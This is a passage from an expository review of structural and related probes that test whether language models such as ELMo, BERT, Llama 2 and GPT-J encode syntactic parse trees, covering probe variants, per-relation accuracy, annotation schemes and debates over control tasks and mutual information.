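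In the table, each word's squared distance to "rust" is also its depth. One probe can measure both distance and depth here only because "rust" is at the origin. The distance loss doesn't encourage the map to put the root there, since adding the same vector to every word would change the measured depths without changing any of the distances.

### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the usual divisions of the Penn Treebank. They compared ELMo and BERT with four baselines that should be useful to a parser but unable to parse by themselves:

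- **Chain.** Each word links to the next one.
- **No context.** The probe uses ELMo's context-free word vectors.
- **Blurred.** Each word gets a weighted average of all the context-free vectors in the sentence, and the weight halves with each extra word of distance.
- **Random network.** The context-free vectors pass through an LSTM layer of the same size as ELMo's, with random weights.

The table gives their scores. The distance correlation measures how well the probe ranks the other words by distance from a given word, and the depth correlation measures how well it ranks words by depth. For both, 1 is a perfect ranking.

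| Vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation | Correct root | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| No context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Blurred | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Random network | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% | 0.88 |
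| Larger BERT, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

The random network is the most useful comparison because it can mix information between words just as ELMo's first layer can, but has learned nothing from text. Its trees were mostly chains linking each word to the next, with simple changes, and ELMo recovered 17 percentage points more of the links. The probe also did very badly with context-free vectors, so it can't produce parse trees from just any informative vectors. It may still have learned part of the parsing from its own training trees.

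Context accounts for only part of the root scores. Even without it, the probe found the root in over half the sentences, presumably because some words, especially verbs, are much more likely than others to be the root. Contextual vectors raised this share by about 32 to 36 percentage points.

The best UUAS is 82.5%, so the probe missed more than one link in six. Hewitt and Manning described these results as evidence that "entire syntax trees" are embedded in the vectors, but it would be more accurate to call the trees approximate.

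The test is strict because it requires a single linear map to give the right distance for all pairs of words, including those with no direct link. Hewitt and Manning expected that almost any deep neural network would parse more accurately from the same vectors, but the network's success would reveal less about how the vectors are arranged. They developed the hypothesis while studying LSTMs like ELMo and then applied it to BERT without changes. BERT's higher scores make it less likely that the hypothesis fits only one kind of network.

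### A small part of the space

In the main experiment, B had as many rows as columns, so the mapped vectors had as many dimensions as the originals. Hewitt and Manning then reduced the number of rows, k, to find out how many dimensions were needed to represent tree distance. For ELMo and both sizes of BERT, UUAS stopped improving once k reached 64 or 128. The information about tree distance therefore fits in a small part of a space of 768 or 1,024 dimensions, leaving room for other information about the word.

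They found it curious that three different models needed about the same number of dimensions. Part of the explanation may be that fitting a tree of n words exactly takes n − 1 dimensions, so 64 dimensions are enough for any sentence of up to 65 words. Fewer dimensions would force errors in long sentences, while many more would help only if different sentences used different directions.

Many later studies set k to 64. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses this size with the original loss. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. They fitted probes to five transformers, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and found that accuracy varied widely between grammatical relations.

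### Sentences with attractors

Tree distance could explain how a model gets agreement right, because in the Penn Treebank analysis the subject is closer to the verb than any attractor is.

In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt illustrates this with four sentences that have a singular subject and an increasing number of plural nouns before the verb. The probe, applied to layer 16 of the larger BERT, kept the subject close to the verb in all four, but the full trees contained errors that no ordinary parser would make, such as linking "the" to a verb.

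Hewitt cautions that this is not the same as an agreement test. BERT's input included the correct verb, so its vectors could have linked the subject and verb just because both were singular. Hewitt then gave BERT an ungrammatical sentence with a singular subject and a plural verb. The subject and verb were still close together, which suggests that BERT isn't just matching words by grammatical number.

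Hewitt offered these few sentences as an illustration and left a proper study to others. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues later tested structural probes on 80,000 controlled sentences (*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, 2025). The probes lost accuracy as the subject and verb moved farther apart, though on natural text they still did far better than distances between unmapped vectors.

### Splitting the map into a rotation and a scaling

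Any matrix B is the product of three simpler ones, B = UDVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect the space and D stretches or shrinks it along each axis. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, noticed that U has no effect on the probe, because rotating all the points together doesn't change the distances between them. That leaves

‖D Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

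The orthogonal probe learns the rotation Vᵀ and the scaling D separately. In principle it can represent the same distances as the original probe. The advantage is that each number in D shows how much one direction affects the distance, and a value near zero means that direction has almost no effect.

On the larger BERT, the orthogonal probe used 189 of the 1,024 directions and reached a distance correlation of 0.842, compared with 0.843 for the original probe. When Limisiewicz and Mareček removed the rotation and allowed only the scaling, the correlation fell to 0.513. So the probe needs the rotation to find the directions that encode trees, because that information is not stored in particular entries of BERT's vectors.

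The probe needed far fewer directions for depth than for distance. When penalised for using many directions, it still reached a depth correlation of 0.822 with a single direction, but a distance correlation of only 0.746 with 14. This is expected from the geometry, because depth is one number per word and could lie along a line, while distances in a branching tree need a separate direction for each link.

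They also trained one rotation for several tasks at once, each with its own scaling. One task was to predict distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. The probe used 62 directions for parse-tree depth, and it also used 48 of these for parse-tree distance. The directions for parse trees and those for WordNet did not overlap, which is good evidence that BERT represents syntax and this kind of word meaning separately. The orthogonal probe was also less able to memorise randomly generated trees. Its correlation with the random trees in its training data was 0.220 for distance and 0.136 for depth, compared with 0.242 and 0.206 for the original probe.

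### Non-linear distances

There is no obvious reason why a network should store trees in a form that suits a linear map. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the matrix B but changed how the probe measures distance. Their most successful version uses a radial basis function (RBF), which gives

distance² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. The probe has exactly as many parameters as before, so a better score can't be due to a larger probe. White and colleagues tested it on a multilingual version of BERT in six languages, and UUAS rose in all of them, by between 2.6 points in Basque and 8.4 in Tamil. In English it rose from 58.0% to 62.8%. Two other non-linear functions gave no consistent improvement.

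White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly. They pointed out that the RBF formula resembles the one for attention weights, which also takes the exponential of a similarity between two mapped vectors. BERT might therefore store syntax in a form that attention can use.

However, the higher UUAS is weak evidence for that conclusion. For any given B, the RBF distance increases with the ordinary squared distance. Both measures therefore rank all pairs of words in the same order, so a linear probe with the same B would give the same minimum spanning trees as the RBF probe. The gain must come from training, which produced a B better suited to recovering trees.

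This may be because the squared RBF distance can never exceed 2, so the probe cannot match long tree distances and its training concentrates on words that are close together. That helps the probe find direct links, which are all that UUAS measures. The distance correlation, which covers all pairs of words, fell in three of the six languages, including English.

Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the result because they found the description of the probe unclear. They designed a simpler RBF probe, which had a small advantage over the linear probe. On the last layer, it scored 69.7% against the linear probe's 66.7% with the smaller BERT, and 60.8% against 60.1% with the larger one.

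### Curved space

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) made a more fundamental change by measuring distances in hyperbolic space, which is curved. The number of words in a tree can grow exponentially with depth. In flat space, the room grows much more slowly with distance from the centre, so the branches become crowded. In hyperbolic space, the room also grows exponentially.

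Their probe maps each word to a point inside a ball of radius 1. The distance between points x and y is

d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)))

The denominator shrinks towards zero near the edge of the ball, so two points there can be very far apart even if the Euclidean distance between them is small. The root can be near the centre and deeper words near the edge. As before, training fits the squared distance to the tree distance. Unlike the RBF formula, this formula can rank pairs of words differently from Euclidean distance, so it can produce trees that no linear probe would produce from the same points.

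With 64 dimensions and the same Penn Treebank data, the hyperbolic probe did better than the original probe on every set of contextual vectors. UUAS rose from 77.0% to 79.8% for ELMo, from 79.8% to 83.7% for the smaller BERT, and from 81.7% to 85.9% for layer 16 of the larger BERT. The improvement was greatest for long sentences and for link types that tend to span many words. On vectors that contain no syntax, the hyperbolic probe did slightly worse, scoring 25.8% against 26.8% on ELMo's context-free vectors. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that their probe is more sensitive to syntax without being a better parser on its own.

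The hyperbolic probe's result is better evidence than the RBF result that a flat map misses some of the structure in BERT's vectors. But the main comparison leaves out the random network, the strongest of the original baselines, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on what BERT learned. Trees also don't require curved space, since the perpendicular layout shows that squared distance in flat space can fit any tree exactly, given enough dimensions. The hyperbolic probe had its largest advantage with few dimensions, where flat space would be most crowded.

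### Using angles to recover the type of link

Distance alone leaves out much of what a parse is meant to show, such as which noun is the subject. In both "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat", each noun is one link from the verb. A structural probe could therefore recover both trees perfectly without indicating who is chasing whom. The depth probe doesn't help either, because the two nouns are equally deep.

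*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) introduced the polar probe, which uses the direction from one word to the other as well as the distance between them. The distance shows whether the two words are syntactically linked, and the direction shows the type of link.

For two linked words, let s = hᵢ − hⱼ be the difference between their vectors. The probe is still a single matrix B, but training adds a second term to the loss:

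average over pairs of links of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

The cosine is 1 when two links point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The target t is 1 if the links are of the same type and 0 otherwise. All subject links should therefore point in one direction, and all object links in a direction perpendicular to it.

After training, Diego-Simón and colleagues combined the links of each type into a typical direction. They then labelled each link in a new, unlabelled tree with the type whose typical direction it matched best. A link points the opposite way if its two words swap roles, so its direction also shows which word is the head.

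The two parts of the loss can conflict. In the exact layout for "The keys to the cabinet rust", every link has its own direction. But the polar probe is trained to give the links from "The" to "keys" and from "the" to "cabinet" the same direction, because both join a determiner to a noun. If they share a direction, these two steps cancel out on the path between the determiners, and the squared distance between the determiners is 2, although they are four links apart. So no map can satisfy both parts of the loss exactly, even for this short sentence.

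Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on English web text with three models. Despite the compromise, it recovered about as many links as the structural probe did. They also measured the labelled attachment score, which counts a link only if it joins the right words, has the right type and identifies the right head. At layer 16, the best layer in each model, the score was 70.2% for the larger BERT, 62.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 60.6% for Mistral 7B. The Llama 2 score was nearly double what they could get from the structural probe. The much older BERT probably did best because its vectors draw on the words to the right as well as those to the left.

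To check how much of the type information came from the map, they measured how often two links of the same type pointed in more similar directions than two links of different types. Chance is 50%. The polar probe reached 95%, the structural probe 74%, and the unmapped vectors 80%. A polar probe trained on a model with random weights scored 50%, so the probe can't create these directions by itself. The unmapped vectors' high score suggests part of the task is easy. Nouns tend to be near nouns and verbs near verbs, so the direction from a noun to a verb already narrows down the type of link.

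The polar probe worked best with 128 dimensions, close to the number the structural probe needs. It also gave similar results for the same clause in longer and shorter sentences. For example, it mapped the words of the main clause in "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher" to almost the same positions as in "The book fascinates my teacher".

The same method works for some relations that are not grammatical. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, gave language models short descriptions of relations such as family trees, metro maps and the positions of objects ("The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt."). They listed the objects again at the end in a fixed order and probed the vectors of that list, so that the probe could not rely on how close the objects were in the description.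 In the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, predicted distances correlated at about 0.8 with the true ones, and directions correlated at 0.5 to 0.7 with the type of relation. Both correlations were close to zero when the model's weights were random. Accuracy fell as the number of objects increased, in some cases by more than half when two were added.

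## Which parts of a parse the vectors keep and which they lose

The best structural probe for BERT misses about one link in seven. UUAS averages over all the links in a treebank, so it does not show which kinds the probe misses. In the Penn Treebank sentences that Vigneaux and colleagues used for training, four kinds account for 42% of all links. They join a preposition to the word its phrase modifies, a preposition to its object, a determiner to its noun, and two nouns in a compound. Adverbial clauses account for less than 1%, so a probe could get every one of them wrong and lose less than a point of UUAS.

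### Long links and deep links

In their 2025 study, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained structural and polar probes on the three models from their polar-probe study (the larger BERT, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) and checked whether each true link appeared in the recovered tree. On natural text, accuracy fell as the two linked words stood farther apart and as the head lay deeper in the tree. For heads ten links below the root, the probes did about as badly as unmapped vectors. The surprisal of the two words made little difference.

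These properties are related in natural text, so the researchers also trained a classifier to predict from them whether the probe would recover a given link. Distance and depth were again the best predictors. For a cleaner test, they generated their 80,000 controlled sentences from three patterns, each with up to three levels of nesting:

- **Prepositional phrases:** The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves.
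- **Centre embedding:** The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves.
- **Right branching:** The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves.

Putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", tests the effect of distance alone, because it adds no other noun that could be the subject. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's, perhaps because the polar probe is also trained on the type of each link.

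The test of depth used the innermost subject and verb in centre-embedded sentences, such as "fox protects", which stay next to each other however many clauses surround them. Accuracy fell by a similar amount as the nesting increased. This is weaker evidence about the probes, because unmapped vectors did equally well on these adjacent pairs. People also struggle with three levels of nesting, so the models may not represent such sentences well. When distance and depth conflicted, distance mattered more. Within a single centre-embedded sentence, the probes recovered the inner pairs, which are deeper but closer together, more often than the outer pairs.

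Diego-Simón and colleagues concluded from the weak effect of surprisal that probes should work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep links. That is a reasonable guess, but a sentence can contain surprising words and still make sense, so experiments with invented words test it more directly.

### When another noun is next to the verb

The probes also failed on one of the simplest patterns in agreement research. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", they tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". A tree has a fixed number of links, so the extra one displaced a correct one, often the link between the preposition and its noun. Even with one prepositional phrase, more parses were wrong than correct. The probes did better on BERT, whose vectors also draw on later words.

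This does not mean that the models fail to identify the subject. The largest GPT-2 chose the right verb in 96% of Marvin and Linzen's sentences with a prepositional phrase, and Llama 2 and Mistral are much stronger models. More likely, either the linear probe misreads the vectors or the models identify the subject in some way that doesn't depend on tree distance.

Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that the polar probe made more errors when the noun next to the verb had the same number as the subject. This is compatible with agreement tests, where nouns of the opposite number cause errors. If the subject is plural and the other noun is singular, a plural verb matches only the subject, which could help the probe choose the right link, but if both nouns are plural, the verb matches both. Ungrammatical verb forms also made the probe less accurate. Hewitt's example with a mismatched verb suggested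 that BERT does more than match words by number, but number does seem to help bring a subject and its verb together in the probe's space.

The researchers suggest several reasons for these failures. Most links in the training trees join adjacent words, so the probe may learn to favour short links. The models may also store syntax in a non-linear form that a linear map distorts, or may not represent some of the structure at all. The hyperbolic probe's advantage on long sentences gives some support to the non-linear explanation. Training a probe on more sentences with long links, which Diego-Simón and colleagues recommend as future work, would be an easy way to test whether the training trees bias it towards short ones.

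### Scores for each kind of link

Vigneaux and colleagues split UUAS into separate scores for 42 kinds of link. Each score is the share of true links of that kind that the probe recovers, and the probe doesn't have to name the kind. UUAS is the average of these scores, weighted by how common each kind is.

The table shows some of the kinds of link, from best recovered to worst. For each kind, it gives the number of examples in the training trees and the linear distance within which 90% of the links fall.

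| Recovery | Kind of link | Example | Training examples | 90% are within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Fixed expression | **up** **to** 40 cookies | 1,393 | 1 word |
| Best | Passive auxiliary and verb | the keys **were** **stolen** | 7,448 | 2 words |
| Good | Adjective and noun | **rusty** **keys** | 60,276 | 2 words |
| Good | "Be" and predicate | the keys **are** **rusty** | 9,161 | 4 words |
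| Fair | Noun and relative clause | the **keys** that she **lost** | 7,686 | 9 words |
| Fair | Coordinated words | **keys** and **locks** | 24,378 | 13 words |
| Worst | Parataxis | I **learned** my lesson: don't **forget** to set the timer | 1,643 | 17 words |
| Worst | Adverbial clause | the cookies **burned** because I **forgot** them in the oven | 6,210 | 17 words |

A lack of training examples does not explain the low scores. Adverbial clauses are nearly as common as passive auxiliaries, and parataxis (two clauses side by side without a conjunction) is slightly more common than fixed expressions. The probes also recovered a verb's objects better than its subject. In general, they do well on short links within a phrase and badly on links between clauses. A tree with a high UUAS can therefore connect the main parts of a long sentence incorrectly.

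### Distance and the diversity of heads

Vigneaux and colleagues then looked for properties that would predict the score of each kind of link. For the smaller BERT, they arrived at

score ≈ 1.045 − 0.252 L + 0.163 S − 0.082 H

where L is the average logarithm of the linear distance, S is the standard deviation of that logarithm, and H is the diversity of the heads. Together these explain 74% of the variation between the 42 kinds. With natural logarithms, doubling the distance of every link of one kind would lower its predicted score by about 17 percentage points. S has a positive effect because, for a given average, more varied distances include more short links, which are easy.

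The diversity measure is less familiar:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of links of this kind whose head is the word x, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words' vectors, from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for identical ones. Four equally common heads give a diversity of 2 bits if they are unrelated and 0 bits if their vectors are identical. Each additional bit lowers the predicted score by about 8 points. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

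The other four models (DeBERTa-v3, ModernBERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J) showed the same pattern. The three properties explained 61% to 75% of the variation, and each had an effect in the same direction in every model, although the effect of S was not statistically significant in ModernBERT. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored about three UUAS points below the smaller BERT, so a larger model did not always give better trees.

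Distance affects some kinds of link more than others. For auxiliaries and negation, the probe's accuracy falls steadily with the logarithm of distance. For a clause that serves as the object of a verb, as in "I think he needs cookies", accuracy hardly falls, even though these links have the widest range of distances. So the probe can't simply be joining words that are close together.

Vigneaux and colleagues regard the effect of head diversity as a limit on abstraction. If a model represented "adverbial clause" as a fully general relation, it shouldn't matter which verbs the clauses modify. But the probe might cause part of this effect. A single linear map has to work for every head, which is harder when the heads' vectors are very different, even if the model treats them all alike. The study also covers only English, with one probe trained at each point in each network.

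To check that the patterns did not come from the treebank or the scoring method, they repeated the analysis on a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that other researchers had trained on sentences with shuffled words. Its best UUAS was 9.3%, compared with 81.5% for the smaller BERT. The effect of distance disappeared, and fixed expressions went from the best-recovered links to some of the worst. The patterns therefore depend on what a model learns from ordered text. However, this check cannot separate syntax from word order, because the shuffled model lacks much more than grammar. Linking each word to the next one recovers 48.9% of the links in the Penn Treebank, so a score of 9.3% means the probe could not even find neighbouring words.

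### Two trees for the same sentence

A probe's score also depends on the annotation scheme. In Universal Dependencies (UD), as the chef sentence showed, "be" and prepositions hang from content words, such as nouns and verbs. *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies* (Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues, 2018) proposes an alternative that gives function words a larger role, with rules for converting trees between the two schemes. In "Peter talked to Mary", SUD makes "to" the head of "Mary", because the preposition determines where the phrase can appear. In "I'm happy about this", it makes "be" the root.

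Both differences affect the parse of "The keys to the cabinet are rusty". Under the rules in Universal Dependencies' *Specific constructions*, "rusty" is the root, "keys" and "are" depend on it, and "cabinet" depends directly on "keys". In SUD, "are" is the root, "keys" and "rusty" depend on it, and "cabinet" depends on "to", which depends on "keys".

| Pair of words | Tree distance in UD | Tree distance in SUD |
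|---|---|---|
| keys – are | 2 | 1 |
| cabinet – are | 3 | 3 |
| keys – cabinet | 1 | 2 |
| keys – rusty | 1 | 2 |
| cabinet – rusty | 2 | 4 |

"Keys" is closer to the verb than "cabinet" is in both trees, but most of the distances differ. The SUD tree is also taller, with four links from the root to the lowest word instead of three.

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, tested which scheme fits the vectors better. For 13 languages, they trained probes on the same treebanks in both schemes, using vectors from a multilingual BERT and from a separate ELMo for each language. They combined the distance and depth probes to get trees with heads, then counted how many words had the right head.

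The probe scored higher with UD than with SUD in most languages, by an average of 3 points at BERT's layer 7 and 4 points when it used a weighted mixture of layers. In Italian and Japanese, the gap was 10 points or more in some layers. In Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, the probe scored higher with SUD in some layers. These three languages often use word endings where English uses prepositions, so the two schemes give them similar trees. Converting from UD to SUD raises the average tree height only from 3.0 to 3.4 in the Turkish treebank, but from 4.4 to 8.2 in the Japanese one. Across the languages, UD's advantage tended to be larger where the conversion increased tree height more (a correlation of 0.82).

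Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers, which could adjust BERT's own weights, and these identified 89.9% of heads correctly in UD and 89.6% in SUD. The difference is therefore specific to the probes, and doesn't arise because SUD trees are harder to parse. The distance between linked words can't explain it either, because UD's links are slightly longer on average.

The probe might favour UD because its trees are shallower than SUD's, whether or not BERT organises sentences around content words. The correlation with height points to this explanation, which is simpler than the one the study's title suggests, that language models prefer one formalism. Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that probes do worse on deeper links, and SUD trees have more of these.

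### Subjects and verbs in embedded clauses

If a model's vectors contain distinctions that the annotation leaves out, a probe trained on that annotation might still reveal them. Chen and Chin, in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for such distinctions in three kinds of question:

- **Finite** (the second verb has a tense): "What did she think he ate?"
- **Infinitival** (it follows "to"): "What did she expect him to eat?"
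- **Bare** (it has neither): "What did she see him eat?"

They trained structural probes on UD trees for 13 left-to-right models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Then they measured the distance between the embedded subject ("him" or "he") and the embedded verb in 1,000 sets of these questions. They count the two words as one link apart in all three versions, so a probe that reflected only the annotation should give the same distance each time.

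In all 13 models and at most layers, the distance was shorter in the finite version than in the bare version, and longer in the infinitival version. The changes were modest, about 5% to 20% of the bare version's distance, which was about 2 to 3. The extra word "to" could explain the longer infinitival distance but not the shorter finite one, because "he ate" and "him eat" are both pairs of adjacent words.

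Chen and Chin base their explanation on Noam Chomsky's theory of phases, in which the grammar builds a sentence in stages. When a stage, or phase, is complete, most of its contents become inaccessible to later steps. On their analysis, a finite clause adds two phases, one around the verb and its object and a larger one around the whole clause. An infinitival clause adds only the inner phase, and a bare clause adds neither. They propose that words inside the same phase have more similar vectors. In the infinitival version, the edge of the inner phase separates the subject from the verb. The finite version has that edge too, but its outer phase contains both words, which would make their vectors more similar.

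The theory of phases is about which grammatical operations are possible, so Chen and Chin had to add the assumption about vectors. They also had to assume that the outer phase has a stronger effect than the inner one. They present phases as only one possible account.

A more ordinary explanation is that the annotated distance may vary. On Universal Dependencies' *xcomp* page, "them" is the object of "expect" in "We expect them to change their minds", so the path from "them" to "change" goes through "expect" and has two links. UD's English guidelines treat "let you get" the same way, and GUCorpling's annotation guide does so for "let" and "allow". In a finite clause, such as the one after "thinks" in "She thinks it looks artistic", the subject "it" is one link from its verb, "looks".

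If the probes' training trees follow these guidelines, a probe should put "he" closer to "ate" than "him" is to "eat", even if phases play no role. The intervening "to" could then account for the extra distance in the infinitival version. Chen and Chin checked the distances in their questions and found them constant for 98.8% of the sets, but they used an automatic parser with its own annotation scheme, which they considered equivalent to UD for these links. They acknowledge in a footnote that attaching the pronoun to the main verb would increase the distance, but they rely on the parser's results to rule out a difference between versions.

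One of their controls fits this explanation. They used "expect" as the main verb in both the finite and infinitival versions, so the verb's meaning could not cause the difference. The finite distance was still shorter than the infinitival distance in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39. It was shorter than the bare distance in nine models and longer in four. The most consistent result is therefore the difference between finite and infinitival clauses, as expected from the UD guidelines.

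A second result is harder to explain with the annotation. Chen and Chin also measured the distance from "what" to the embedded subject, and in every model it was larger in the finite question than in the infinitival one. UD predicts the opposite, with two links in the finite question and three in the infinitival. The measured order would follow if the probe wrongly attached "what" to the main verb, which is closer to it in the sentence than the embedded verb is. "He" would then be three links from "what", and "him" would be two. The distances alone don't show whether this happened.

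Chen and Chin also ran a causal intervention, replacing the model's early-layer vector for the main verb in one question, such as "expect", with the vector for a verb like "think" from a matching question. The text stayed the same, so any change in the measured distances had to come from the replaced vector. According to their account, this swap should move the embedded subject closer to its verb and farther from "what", and the reverse swap should do the opposite.

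All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models, typically by 0.2 to 0.6. In three of the other five models, the subject and verb moved apart when they were predicted to move closer. Swapping two verbs of the same class had smaller effects with no consistent direction. For each change, Chen and Chin used the largest significant effect among up to three neighbouring layers, so the predicted direction did not have to hold in all of those layers.

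The intervention is good evidence that the main verb affects how these models represent the words after it, beyond the effects of "to" or the verb's tense, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. A verb like "think" makes the next noun likely to be the subject of a new clause, while the noun after "expect" can be an object. Replacing one verb with the other could shift both distances for that reason alone. A better test of phases would use sentences where the phases differ but UD's guidelines give the same distances. Chen and Chin also leave open whether the models' predictions depend on the structure they measured.

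### When each part of the tree appears

In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) examined whether the links between larger parts of a sentence, which probes have difficulty with, also take more layers to form. They combined the structural probe with the expected layer that Tenney and colleagues had used for edge probing, training a probe for each layer on a weighted average of that layer and all those below it. They then separately scored the links inside phrases and the links from the main verb to its direct dependents. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the first group includes the links within "the film" and "positive reviews", and the second includes the links from "received" to "film" and "reviews".

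In 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, both sizes of BERT built the phrases first. The links from the main verb had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types the researchers tested. In GPT-2, the phrases and the links from the main verb appeared at about the same layers, so not every transformer shares BERT's order.

There are two reasons for caution about the order in BERT. Niu and colleagues pointed out that the expected layer is an average, so it can be higher just because improvement is spread over more layers. Links inside phrases also tend to be shorter, and Vigneaux and colleagues found that BERT's deeper layers are better at recovering distant links. The network may therefore be connecting nearby words before distant ones instead of completing phrases before clauses.

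Someya and colleagues also tested whether this timing was related to agreement errors. They gave BERT 1,000 pairs of sentences like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", with "avoids" in the ungrammatical version. The smaller BERT scored the correct sentence higher in 984 pairs and the larger one in 983. The links from the main verb tended to form earlier than usual when the smaller model failed, and later than usual when the larger one did. Someya and colleagues concluded that there is an optimal time to connect the main parts of a sentence. But this is little more than a hypothesis, because it rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, with opposite effects.

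## What a successful probe proves about the vectors

Claims that a model's vectors contain syntax usually rest on an argument with two premises:

1. A probe can recover some property, such as parts of speech or parse trees, from the vectors.
2. The probe could not have done this just from the identity of each word, or from what it learned in its own training.

If both premises are true, the vectors must encode the property. The first is easy to check, but the second is harder. A probe can label many words correctly without using context, and one trained on 40,000 parsed sentences may learn a good deal of grammar from them. Graichen and colleagues found 147 studies that use probes, so a lot of research depends on the second premise.

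### Probing for arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained each kind of probe twice on the same vectors, once with the real labels and once on a control task with arbitrary labels.

For parts of speech, every word in the vocabulary gets one tag at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. Suppose the draw makes "the" a verb, "keys" an adjective, "rust" a number and "spread" a preposition:

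| Sentence | Real tags | Arbitrary tags |
|---|---|---|
| The keys rust | determiner, noun, verb | verb, adjective, number |
| The rust spread | determiner, noun, verb | verb, number, preposition |

The real tag of "rust" depends on its role in the sentence, but its arbitrary tag in the control task is always "number". Grammar doesn't help predict the arbitrary tag. To get it right in a new sentence, the probe has to identify the word from its vector and recall the tag "rust" had in training. A high score on the control task therefore means that the probe is good at memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

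Hewitt and Liang also made a control task for finding each word's head. Every occurrence of a given word follows the same rule, attaching to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The table shows their results for the first contextual layer of ELMo. The bilinear probe scores each pair of words by combining their vectors through a single matrix. The neural network probes have one hidden layer.

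| Task | Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Network, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Network, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Finding the head | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Finding the head | Network, 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The large network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at real parts of speech but over 20 points better at arbitrary ones, so its extra capacity was mostly useful for memorising. On heads, it learned the arbitrary rule slightly better than the real one. Its 92.3% on real heads is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, though this doesn't prove that it memorised them. With an untrained network in ELMo's place, the same probe scored 86.5%, so about six points came from what ELMo had learned.

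Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe predicted parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and then guess the tag from the word.

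The structural probe does well by this standard. Limisiewicz and Mareček found that it could barely memorise random trees, so its success on real parse trees must depend on something in the vectors.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to choosing probes by selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table of words and their tags, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. But people also memorise a lot when they learn a language, starting with its words. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that their large network often mislabelled names like "Systems" as plurals, and suspected that it was combining clues in a way that ELMo does not. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the more accurate probe still makes fewer mistakes overall, so it is less likely to mislead us about what the vectors contain.

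An alternative to control tasks, which change the labels, is to keep the real labels and degrade the vectors, for example by replacing each contextual vector with a fixed one for the same word. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as the control is random. Control tasks are still useful for showing how much a probe could have achieved by itself, even if the most selective probe isn't always the best one.

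### The information is already in the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues also had a more fundamental objection, which applies to any probe. Let T be a label, such as a word's part of speech, and let R be the vectors. The entropy H(T) is our uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the vectors. The difference is the mutual information, the amount that the vectors reveal about the label:

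I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Probing studies seem to be meant to measure how much information the vectors contain about a linguistic property. A probe can only underestimate this amount, because a poor probe leaves more uncertainty about the property than necessary. The most accurate probe gives the best estimate, even if that probe is large, so there is no reason to insist on a simple one.

The trouble is that BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S and nothing else. By the data-processing inequality, a computation cannot add information about T that wasn't in its input:

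I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

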